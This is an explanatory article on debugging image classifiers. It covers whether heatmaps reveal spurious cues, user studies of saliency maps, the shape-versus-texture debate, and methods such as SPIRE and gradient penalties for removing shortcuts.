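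where $\nabla h_c$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations. With a gradient of (0.2, 0.5) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.52, so more of the concept would raise the score.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it did not falsely flag normal networks. But when they supplied only parts of the hand, such as the wrist, the scores did not differ significantly between faulty and normal networks. TCAV had trouble detecting the blur even when blur was supplied as a concept. ACE, a related method, finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, so the engineer might not have to think of the tag. But it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and it did not work for stripes or blur.

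The ranking of training images had a similar weakness. More tagged training images appeared near the top when the test image was tagged, but the engineer again has to choose a tagged test image first. The top-ranked images also came from the correct class more often when the network was faulty, so someone who takes that match as a good sign would trust the faulty network more.

### What people decide after seeing a heatmap

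Both planted-fault papers also include user studies. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people, most of whom reported experience with machine learning, through a university mailing list. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at photographs of dogs with the network's answers and heatmaps, and rated whether the company should sell the network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

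They firmly rejected networks with random labels or a randomised last layer, and a network that had to classify unfamiliar breeds. The main reason they gave was the wrong breed names, and they seldom mentioned the maps. A network that relied on the backgrounds was a better test of the maps, because its answers were presumably correct on photographs with the same backgrounds. These are the average ratings:

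| Heatmap | Normal network | Network relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

For this fault, the paper's summary goes too far in stating that people fail to identify defective models using heatmaps. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the ratings fell by 1.5 and 1.8 points, and most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, though some recommended the network anyway. With integrated gradients, participants rated the faulty network slightly higher than the normal one. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it does not measure how much the maps added.

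The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had such a group, and 200 participants. Some received an explicit hint about possible spurious cues and the others did not. The median ratings, on the same scale, were:

| Explanation | Normal, no hint | Faulty, no hint | Normal, hint | Faulty, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranking of training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

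Without a hint, SmoothGrad and TCAV made people hesitate about the faulty network but not reject it. Only TCAV with a hint brought the median down to 2. The ranking of training images did not help people distinguish the networks.

Only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field, so engineers might do better. But practitioners in the bird study also misread heatmaps, for instance by assuming that any feature that led to a correct label must be a good one.

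### Can people predict what the network will do?

A rating depends on both a person's understanding of the network and their standards for selling it. Asking people to predict the network's answer on a new image tests understanding more directly. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran such a test online with separate groups of participants. LRP heatmaps helped people notice some of the features the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. Alqaraawi (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications*, concludes from a longer series of studies that heatmaps improve such predictions "only moderately".

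One of the studies in that thesis shows how people can misread an accurate display. Forty people without technical backgrounds made animations with an app that aligned each photograph with the previous one. The app used an older image-matching algorithm, not a CNN. For ten of them, it marked the points it had detected. Some thought the markers worked like a camera's autofocus and should follow the moving character, although the app needed points on the still background. Two chose the plainest background for this reason, which was the worst choice. Across two tasks, people with these markers explained their choice correctly in 8 of 20 cases, compared with 10 of 20 without markers and 16 of 20 when they could see the aligned result.

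*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of prediction, and its results are more favourable to heatmaps. It recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed responses from about 240 of them for each of three tasks. Each person saw five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated the whole process twice with new examples. One control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the network, produced by a general model of visual attention.

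In the first task, the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 62% for people who had seen no maps. SmoothGrad and occlusion maps also helped significantly. The second task used leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. Gradient maps raised accuracy from about 75% to 85%.

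The third task used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the network had misclassified. People without maps were correct about 60% of the time, and no group given maps from any of the six methods did better.

Colin and colleagues tested whether the quality of the maps could explain their results. A common test of faithfulness is to delete the pixels a map ranks highest and record how far the class score falls. Methods that did well on this test were no more useful to people, and possibly less so. They favor the explanation that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. The location is enough to guess the rule if the map highlights the snow, but not if it highlights a fox's ears for both species. Maps were indeed less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, but three tasks are too few to rule out other reasons, such as differences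 between the networks.

These results are a warning for anyone who chooses a heatmap method by its faithfulness score. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) proposes new faithfulness tests and tries them on a network with a planted spurious correlation. The tests favour a smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients over the plain version, so the paper describes it as the most promising method for revealing the fault. A user study would be needed to show whether people find the fault more often with the favoured version.

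In *CX-ToM*, Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021) try to show what the network responds to, which heatmaps leave out. Their explanations name the smallest change in recognisable features that would alter the answer, such as adding stripes to a dog so that the network answers "thylacine". They report that people predict which images the network will classify correctly better with these explanations than with heatmaps. An independent comparison would be more convincing, since they designed one of the methods compared.

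### Heatmaps as a source of hypotheses

People who defend heatmaps can accept most of these findings if they claim only that a map can suggest a hypothesis, which the engineer then tests by changing the image. The husky task supports this claim, because people learned a rule about the background from a few maps, and so does the discovery of the horse tag. Adebayo and colleagues themselves concluded in 2022 that heatmaps can help confirm a visible cue if the engineer has images with the cue and makes the map for the right class.

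However, confirming a suspicion is the less valuable use of heatmaps. An engineer who already suspects the tag can paste it into 100 X-rays and count how many answers change, which is how the researchers established that their networks were faulty. This takes little more work than making heatmaps, and it avoids the false alarms that the heatmaps produced for networks that ignored the tag. Heatmaps are most valuable when she has no suspicion yet, but their usefulness then depends on whether the cue is visible and whether she happens to look at images that contain it.

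Methods such as SpRAy, which group the heatmaps of a whole class, improve her chances. They cannot help with a cue that is missing from her images, and they may miss blur even when it is present. In those cases she can edit a sample of images from every class without relying on heatmaps, for example by blurring backgrounds, covering corners and shifting colours, and check which edits change the network's answers.

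## When the network and the practitioner disagree, which one should change?

If an engineer covers part of a photograph and the network's answer changes, she has learned that the network uses that part, but she still has to decide whether it should. One view is that a network should use the evidence people would use, because that evidence still holds when the setting changes. A dog is still a dog without its ball, whereas hospital markers and the hands around a tench come from how people took or collected the pictures. The opposing view is that a feature can be valid even if people never use it, in which case the engineer should correct her mental model rather than the network.

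### How reliable does a cue have to be?

Suppose a network has to tell two equally common classes apart. A rule based on the object gives the right label for 90% of images, wherever they come from. A cue in the background matches the label in 95% of the training images, so training favours the cue. Let $q$ be the share of images for which the cue matches the label once the network is in use. A network that relies on the cue has accuracy $q$, so it is more accurate than the object rule only if $q$ exceeds 0.90. If $q$ stays at 0.95, the network is 5 percentage points more accurate than the object rule. If the cue is unrelated to the label in the new setting, $q$ is 0.5 and the network is 40 points less accurate.

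Because the possible loss is so much larger than the gain, a few unfamiliar images are enough to cancel the advantage. If eight out of nine images come from places like those in the training set and the ninth comes from a place where the cue is useless, the two rules are equally accurate:

$$\tfrac{8}{9}\times 0.95+\tfrac{1}{9}\times 0.5=0.90$$

Using the object as well does not help the network. If the two rules make their errors independently, the cue is right in 68% of their disagreements on training images, so a network that combines the rules optimally will always follow the cue when they disagree. Its accuracy is therefore also 50% when $q$ is 0.5.

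A heatmap can't show the value of $q$, because $q$ depends on the images the network will process after release. It also can't show whether the object rule will stay at 90%, as people who prefer human evidence assume. An outline that is clear by day may be hard to make out at night.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

Some of the evidence for revising the mental model comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes them to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that are highly predictive but brittle and incomprehensible to people. On this account, the network has found real information that people can't use.

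Researchers trained networks on images with labels that look wrong. For example, a researcher alters a picture of a dog until a network classifies it as a cat, then labels it "cat". *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains that when the researcher picks the new class at random, only the non-robust features predict the label. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), networks trained only on adversarial images still classified new, natural images well. When the researchers instead removed the non-robust features from the training images, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate on natural images.

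So an engineer who allows only the features that people recognise may have to accept lower accuracy. The right choice again depends on the setting. The value of $q$ for a non-robust feature may be high for ordinary photographs and close to zero for images that an attacker has altered. Such altered images may be a concern for a network that checks faces at a gate but not for one that sorts parts inside a factory.

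Some strange responses come from a network's own weights rather than from a pattern in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these blind spots "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from non-robust features. The engineer can test for a bug by training a second network and giving it the same altered images. If only the first network changes its answer, a bug is the more likely cause. If both do, the pattern is probably in the data, but it may still be spurious, since two networks can learn the same hospital marker.

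### Training networks to look where people look

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, asked whether more accurate networks use the same parts of an image as people do. Their main source of human data was ClickMe, a game in which a person marks the parts of a photograph that seem important for recognising the object, and a CNN tries to name the object from those parts alone. The researchers used rank correlation to compare ClickMe maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs with gradient maps from 84 networks. They then divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between maps from one half of the players and maps from the other half. A score of 100% would mean a network agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

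DenseNet121 scored highest, at 38%. Among more accurate networks, the scores fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, at 85.8% on ImageNet, but its maps had only 22% agreement with people's, no better than those of a network with 63% accuracy. Half of the 84 networks failed to beat a single map that was averaged over many photographs and mostly marks the centre.

Fel and colleagues consider it equally likely that the newer networks have become better than people at this task or that they are exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet. Better performance would be a reason to revise the mental model, while reliance on shortcuts would be a reason to correct the network. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Gradient maps may also describe some network designs less faithfully than others.

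The researchers then trained networks to match the human maps, using a method they call the neural harmonizer. It adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\sum_{i}\left\lVert z(P_i(g))^{+}-z(P_i(h))^{+}\right\rVert_2+\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda_2\sum_k\theta_k^2$$

Here $g$ is the network's gradient map and $h$ is the human map. $P_i$ shrinks a map to one of several sizes, so the two must match in both detail and outline. The function $z$ rescales each map to an average of 0 and standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign keeps only the values above average. A human map with the values 0, 0, 0, 4 and a gradient map with 10, 10, 10, 50 both become 0, 0, 0, 1.73, so the penalty is zero. The last term penalizes large weights $\theta_k$, and each $\lambda$ sets how much its term counts.

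A vision transformer trained this way went from 28.7% to 72.6% agreement with people, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved similarly, while EfficientNetB0 gained agreement but hardly any accuracy. A network's maps can therefore become more human-like without making it less accurate. But part of the transformer's gain may come from the training recipe, since the researchers describe checking the recipe without the penalty only for VGG16 and ResNet50.

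The higher agreement is unsurprising, because the loss rewards it directly. In a separate, more informative experiment, Fel and colleagues revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels in 200 photographs and gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether each showed an animal. As more pixels became visible, accuracy rose in a more human-like way in the harmonised networks than in ordinary ones, although the loss did not require this. But these photographs also came from ImageNet, so the experiment does not test the main argument for human evidence, which is that it still holds when the setting changes.

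### When the human categories need revising

A practitioner also has expectations about which classes resemble each other. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) compares a network's confusions with a hierarchy written by people. For a ResNet20 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, the hierarchy is the dataset's own, which sorts 100 classes into 20 broader groups. The method adds up the network's probabilities within each group, then calculates how much of its uncertainty disappears at the group level. Uncertainty is the entropy $H=-\sum v\ln v$, where $v$ ranges over the probabilities at one level.

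Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with an entropy of 0.95. If all three are trees, the group "trees" gets a probability of 1 and the entropy over groups is zero, so the network is uncertain only about the kind of tree. If the classes belong to three unrelated groups, the entropy stays at 0.95, and the network has confused classes that people consider unrelated.

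One image in the study falls between these cases. The network divided its probability among shark, whale and dolphin. CIFAR-100 puts sharks with the fish and the other two with the aquatic mammals, so if "shark" had a probability of 0.6, grouping the classes would lower the entropy only to 0.67. By this measure the network is partly wrong. But gills and blowholes are hard to see in such small pictures, and the three animals look alike. Boggust and colleagues suggest that the human hierarchy might need to change instead.

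Whether the network should change depends on what it is used for. A group that includes both sharks and dolphins may be more useful than the zoological groups for counting large animals at sea. But if the network is used to warn swimmers, confusing a shark with a dolphin is a serious error, however similar they look.

Most of the network's mistakes did not fit the human hierarchy, because the network grouped images by visual properties such as colour instead of by biology or use. The method does not show which pixels caused a confusion, so an engineer would need another tool for that. Boggust and colleagues also asked four medical experts to audit the labels in a collection of clinical notes. The experts found places where the labels departed from the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. They also found known problems in the classification itself, some of which the organisation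 has recently addressed.

### Do CNNs recognise objects by texture?

Experts have also had to revise their mental models, such as the belief that CNNs build up whole shapes from edges and parts. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this belief in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first gave CNNs silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture, and the networks did much worse than people. But the networks may have done worse because they had never seen such pictures in training.

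The researchers therefore made 1,280 images, from 16 categories, in which shape and texture conflict. A program redrew a photograph of one object in the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The researchers then counted how often the answers from people and four CNNs matched the shape or the texture. Of the human answers that matched either, 95.9% matched the shape. For the CNNs, the share was between 17.2% and 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

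They then retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The share of its answers that matched shape rather than texture rose to 81%, which shows that the preference depends on the training images and is not fixed by the architecture. The network also became more robust to most distortions, though not to blur, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both versions and then fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%.

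Those gains seem to support the case for human evidence, since rain or snow disturbs an object's texture more than its shape. But the stylised paintings also make the training images more varied, and later work suggests that this alone may improve robustness. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cite that work and dispute the original finding as well. They point out three flaws in the conflict images and the way people responded to them:

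- The "texture" often carried colour and pieces of the other object's outline.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object, so the network received more of it.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think of shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed features instead of setting them against each other. They cut photographs into tiles and shuffled them, using a 3 by 3 grid to break up the overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid to break up the parts. To reduce texture they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges, and to remove colour they turned the pictures grey. This is how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

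| | Overall shape broken up | Parts broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning the shape of parts, and that better training reduces this reliance. Neither study gives much support to the old view that a network needs the whole outline, since even the basic ResNet50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the outline was in nine pieces.

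### Why the two tests can disagree

A conflict test measures which feature a network follows when two features indicate different classes. A removal test measures how much the network's accuracy depends on one of them. The network in the invented example, which combines the object and the cue as well as possible, would follow the cue in every conflict. If an engineer removed the cue and the network relied on the object instead, its accuracy would drop only from 95% to 90%. Both results would be correct, even though the conflict test would suggest that the network uses only the cue and the removal test would suggest that it hardly needs the cue.

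A separate problem with removal tests is that one edit may simply do more damage than another. The human results are some evidence of this. Shuffling the small tiles reduced people's accuracy by almost a quarter, while smoothing the texture reduced it by only about 2%.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to compare edits that do equal damage. They described each photograph with a fixed set of simple measurements and calculated $J$, the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from an edit is then

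$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If $J$ falls from 2 to 0.5, the damage is 0.75. At similar levels of damage, all five CNNs in their study lost more accuracy when texture was the target than when shape was, which reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues.

This does not settle the dispute, because Jiang and colleagues changed the edits as well. They bent the images smoothly instead of shuffling tiles, and used an ordinary blur instead of the filter that keeps edges. Burgert and colleagues found that this blur preserved only 66% of the shape information, compared with 80% for the filter, so missing edges may explain some of the accuracy lost to blur. The estimate of damage also depends on which measurements the researchers chose, and a network may be sensitive to damage that those measurements don't capture.

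Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the conflict images. When CNNs could choose from all of ImageNet's classes, their top answer matched the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so the usual ratio of shape to texture answers leaves out most of the answers. The ratio also gives the same score to a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as to one that recognises 80% and 20%.

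Their replacement uses separate images for shape and texture, and scores a network by how high it ranks the right label. On these images ResNet-50 showed almost no preference, with a texture share of 0.49 compared with 0.77 on the older ones. That balance depends partly on the researchers' choice of classes. They took shapes from classes such as hourglasses and textures from others such as strawberries, choosing both to be easy to recognise. A comparison of 32 ResNet-50 networks depends less on this choice. The more accurate networks tended to be better at recognising both shapes and textures, so an engineer who suppresses texture to make a network more human-like may remove useful evidence.

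"CNNs use texture" and "CNNs use shape" are therefore both poor mental models for any particular network. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images more on texture. Fields and residential areas look like textures from above, so a person would probably use texture to recognise them too.

### Settling a particular case

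To check whether a network relies on a feature, an engineer should both remove it from images and add it to others. For the gila woodpecker, she could erase the cactus from some photographs and paste it behind other species in others. If neither edit changes the network's answers, the heatmap was probably wrong to mark the cactus as important. If only pasting the cactus changes them, the network can recognise the bird without the cactus but will make mistakes when another species sits on one. Edits can leave traces that affect the network, so she should also make a similar edit to an unimportant part of the picture for comparison.

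She can estimate $q$ without the network by counting how often the cue matches the label in photographs from another source. If it does in 160 out of 200 random photographs from the place of use, $q$ is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 85%. An object rule that is right 90% of the time would be the better choice, though she should check that 90% on the new photographs too. DeGrave and colleagues warned that a second hospital may share the first one's shortcut, so the source has to resemble the place of use.

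Sometimes no such photographs exist yet, so she needs someone who knows why the cue goes with the label. The skin-cancer network that Dreyer and colleagues audited used rulers as weak evidence for melanoma. If doctors lay a ruler beside the lesions that worry them, the ruler helps predict melanoma in clinic photographs, but it will be useless in an app where patients photograph their own skin. A dermatologist can predict this before anyone collects pictures from the app. Experts may be less certain about what a network should look at instead, and engineers sometimes disagree about this even for everyday objects.

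## How can a correction be put into the training data or the training loss?

An engineer who doesn't want a network to use a cue can retrain it on images in which the cue doesn't help predict the label. She can also retrain it with a loss that penalises it for responding to a region she has marked, even if the cue still predicts the label.

### Breaking the link in the data

Suppose the engineer with the dog detector has 100 photographs with a dog, 80 of which also show a ball, and 100 without a dog, 10 of which show a ball. She can add counterexamples to the link between dogs and balls, meaning photographs of dogs without balls and of balls without dogs. If she adds 70 of each, 80 of the 170 dog photographs and 80 of the 170 others show a ball, so the ball carries no information about the label. If she added only dogs without balls, she would need 700 of them to get the same result.

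Collecting such photographs takes time, so she may prefer to edit the ones she has, erasing balls from some and pasting them into others. But edits leave traces that can mislead the network. If she covers the ball with a grey box only in her dog photographs, every picture with a grey box contains a dog, and the network can learn to identify dogs by the box.

Reweighting needs no new images. She could count each of the 20 dogs without a ball four times in the loss, and each of the 10 balls without a dog nine times. But somebody has to record which images contain a ball. The 10 photographs of a ball without a dog would also count as much as 90, so the network may memorise them. Reweighting can't help with the gila woodpecker in the bird study, because every training image of that species had a cactus.

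Some participants in that study proposed splitting the pine grosbeak class. Splitting a class does not change the images, so it cannot break a link between a class and its background. There is also little evidence that it raises accuracy, since ChannelExplorer reports that it made no difference.

### Measuring reliance, then balancing the images

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, introduce SPIRE, a method that tests a model for such links and then repairs it. SPIRE needs images in which someone has outlined the objects, and they took most of theirs from COCO, a large public collection of photographs. A ResNet18 they trained on COCO detected the tennis racket in 86.6% of racket photographs with a person, but only 41.2% of those without one.

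The network's reliance on people was measured by covering the people in photographs that also contained a racket. This changed the network's answer for "tennis racket" in 63% of the photographs. The saliency map for one of them suggested that the network was ignoring the person, but the network no longer detected the racket when the person was covered.

For the repair, SPIRE sorts the training images into four groups and adds edited copies until the groups are balanced. Plumb and colleagues' example has 200 images, and 90% of the images with a person also have a racket. The last column shows an older method that removes one of the two objects from each image at random.

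| Image contains | Original | After SPIRE | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

SPIRE makes 160 edited copies here. It removes the person from 40 images with both objects and the racket from 40 others, and it adds a racket to 40 images with neither object and a person to 40 others. Half of the 80 copies with something removed contain a racket, as do half of the 80 with something added, so traces of editing don't help predict the label. After random removal, 62% of the images with a person have a racket, compared with 33% of those without, so part of the original link remains.

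Links can also be negative. The COCO network, for example, had learned that a tie is less likely when a cat is in the picture. For such a pair, SPIRE adds cats to equal numbers of images with and without a tie, so the traces of editing again do not predict the label. They did predict it in a controlled experiment where each object appeared in half of the images. When SPIRE balanced a negative link in that experiment, every copy with an added object contained the main object, and no copy with a removed object did. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that this could create a new shortcut.

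The researchers tested about 2,700 pairs of objects on the full collection and found 29 in which covering the second object changed the network's answer at least 40% of the time. One pair was toothbrush and person, although people are no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in the rest. In a controlled experiment, the network hardly relied on the second object in five of 13 other pairs, even when the researchers made the link between the objects very strong. An engineer who only counts which objects occur together would miss the toothbrush pair and wrongly flag those five.

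After the repair, they measured average precision on the original mix of images and on a balanced mix, where the second object does not help:

| Task | Original mix, before and after | Balanced mix, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| COCO objects, 29 pairs | 64.1, 63.7 | 46.2, 47.3 |
| Runway or street | 95.0, 92.8 | 48.9, 83.2 |
| Skin lesions with coloured stickers | 78.3, 78.8 | 71.0, 76.4 |

On COCO, the gap in detection between images with and without the second object shrank by only about 14% on average, so most of the network's reliance on that object remained. Plumb and colleagues had to repair many links at once and retrained only the network's final layer. The network's average precision also rose from 38.9 to 41.3 on UnRel, a collection of objects in unusual surroundings. On a similar collection, SpatialSense, it rose by 0.4 points, which was less than the variation between runs.

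The runway result is much stronger. The original network relied on aeroplanes, so covering them changed its answer for half the runway photographs. No simple edit turns a runway into a street, so SPIRE covered the aeroplanes with grey boxes in every image that had them and added aeroplanes to all the others. The boxes were then correlated with runways, as the aeroplanes had been, and the network might have learned to rely on them instead. It still did far better than the original in a test that used only unedited photographs. The skin-lesion result is less certain because there were too few malignant lesions with stickers, so the researchers had to use edited images in the test as well.

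### When a second shortcut takes over

Real photographs usually contain several cues, and an engineer may know about only one. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars, a set of images with two known cues, to see what happens when someone corrects for just one of them. Each image shows a car in the middle, a background, and another object on the right. The network has to distinguish city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the cars have a matching background, such as an alley behind a hatchback, and 95% have a matching object, such as a fire hydrant. The mismatches are independent, so only 0.25% of the cars have both, or about 20 of the 8,000 training images reported in the paper's supplement.

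One correction they tried was to discard images until each type of car appeared equally often with each background. These are the network's approximate accuracies before and after, calculated from the published differences:

| Training images | Both cues match | Only background wrong | Only object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99% | 83% | 87% | 29% |
| Balanced by background | 95% | 94% | 56% | 57% |

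After the correction, the background no longer affects accuracy, but the object affects it more. When only the object is wrong, accuracy is 36 points below the average on the usual mix, compared with 11 points before the correction. Li and colleagues conclude that suppressing one shortcut amplifies the other. They compare this to Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

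Their measure makes the effect look larger than it is. Before the correction, a matching background helped the network when the object was misleading. A network that ignores the background loses this help, even if it gives the object the same weight as before. Averaged over both kinds of background, a misleading object lowered accuracy by about 33 points before the correction and 38 points after it. Reweighting the groups with a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss increased the drop to about 40 points, while another method that used the same background labels reduced it to about 28. Correcting for one cue therefore doesn't always increase the network's reliance on the other. Still, the fall from 87% to 56% is real, and an engineer whose users photograph cars in ordinary places beside unusual objects would be worse off.

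Reweighting with labels for both cues cut the drop in accuracy when both cues were wrong from 69 points to 16, but it also lowered accuracy on the usual mix of images from 97.6% to 91.6%. Discarding images until every combination was equally common lowered accuracy on the usual mix to 71.1%, which is unsurprising, since only about 80 of the 8,000 images would be left.

Some methods estimate the labels. *Just Train Twice* first trains a network briefly, then gives more weight to the images that network got wrong, assuming the shortcut fails on them. In UrbanCars, the result depended on when the brief training stopped. After one epoch, the network's answers matched the background for 83% of the images and the object for 61%, so the method mainly corrected for the background. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The method then reduced the reliance on the object, but the drop in accuracy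 from a wrong background grew from 15 points to 23.

Li and colleagues also looked for the effect in ImageNet, where many training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a watermark to all the validation images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on images with random watermarks removed most of this drop. Training on restyled photographs, which weakens the reliance on texture, seemed to increase the reliance on the watermark. Adding the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images, and UrbanCars provides better evidence.

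Their own method trains a separate final layer for each kind of edit, and another layer that estimates which of them suits a given image. In UrbanCars, its accuracy was 96.7% on the usual mix of images and 6 points lower when both cues were wrong. It needs no labels for individual images, but someone has to name every cue in advance and provide a way of editing it.

This requirement may be unavoidable. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a proof that no method can identify shortcuts from the training images alone, because two causal accounts can fit the same images but imply different answers about which feature will remain reliable. It adds that engineers increasingly use generative models to make the edits and other models to filter them, but that any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts. *MiMu* (2025), a study of transformers, hypothesizes that cues can also weaken one another,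 with a model relying less on a strong shortcut when a weak one is present, but leaves this interaction for further study.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Explanation-guided training acts on the network's explanations instead of its images. The engineer marks the regions that should not matter, and an added term in the loss penalises the network if they do. The neural harmonizer from the previous comparison of human and network heatmaps belongs to the same family, although it rewards agreement with people. The best-known version for marked mistakes comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*:

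$$L=E+\lambda_1R+\lambda_2W$$

The three parts are

$$E=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\ln p_{nk},\qquad R=\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial S_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^2,\qquad W=\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term, $E$, is the cross-entropy summed over all images $n$ and classes $k$. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$ for image $n$.

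In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the engineer has marked input value $d$ of image $n$ as irrelevant, for example because it is a pixel of the ball, and 0 otherwise. $S_n$ is the sum of the log probabilities $\ln p_{nk}$ over all the classes, and the derivative measures how much $S_n$ would change if that input value changed slightly. Squaring the derivative makes increases and decreases count equally. An image without marks adds nothing to this term, so she does not have to mark every image.

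The third term penalises large weights $\theta_i$, and each $\lambda$ sets how much its term counts, as in the harmonizer's loss.

Ross and colleagues penalised large gradients in irrelevant regions instead of rewarding them in relevant ones because nobody knows how large the gradient in a relevant region should be. If the network already predicts its answer with high confidence, a small gradient there is normal.

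### The same answer with two different losses

An image might have two input values, $x=(1,1)$, where the first describes the animal and the second describes the cue, say the ball. Two models each add up the weighted inputs and turn the sum $z$ into a probability of "dog" by $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. One has weights (1, 2) and the other has weights (3, 0). Both sums are 3, so both models give a probability of 0.953 and have a cross-entropy of 0.049. Training on cross-entropy alone therefore does not favor either model.

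With two classes, the derivative in the second term works out as

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_2}\left[\ln p+\ln(1-p)\right]=w_2(1-2p)$$

where $w_2$ is the weight of the cue. For the first model this is 2 × (1 − 1.905), or −1.81, and its square is about 3.28. For the second model, the weight is 0 and so is the penalty. If $\lambda_1$ is 0.01 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.0001, the total losses are 0.082 and 0.050, so training now favours the model that ignores the ball. The third term favours the other model slightly, because the squares of 1 and 2 add up to 5 and the square of 3 is 9. A large $\lambda_2$ could therefore cancel the correction.

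The difference between the models appears when the inputs conflict. For a picture with a ball but clear evidence against a dog, $x=(-1,1)$, the first model gives "dog" a probability of 0.73 and the second gives it 0.05.

Summing the log probabilities of both classes matters. If the penalty used only the correct class, the first model's penalty would be 0.009, because a confident model's probability hardly changes when the input changes a little. But at $p=0.5$ the factor $1-2p$ is zero, so the summed penalty for a two-class model is zero on an image where the model is completely undecided, however much weight it gives to the ball.

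### What the penalty achieved, and what it can miss

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on Decoy MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network, which had two hidden layers and was not convolutional, correctly classified 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images. When they penalised the gradient in the squares, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as that design achieved on ordinary digits.

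Engineers usually choose the strength of a penalty like this by trying several values and comparing accuracy on held-out images, but if those images contain the same cue, this method favours the network that uses it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the first and second terms are about equally large. Being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger value, their network did no better than guessing.

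They also tried a procedure that needs no marks. It trains a network, treats the pixels with the largest gradients as if someone had marked them, and trains another network that has to avoid them. Repeating this produces a series of networks that rely on different pixels, from which an expert can choose. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already reached normal accuracy. Later networks sometimes relied on the grey squares again, so the expert can't tell from the order which network is best.

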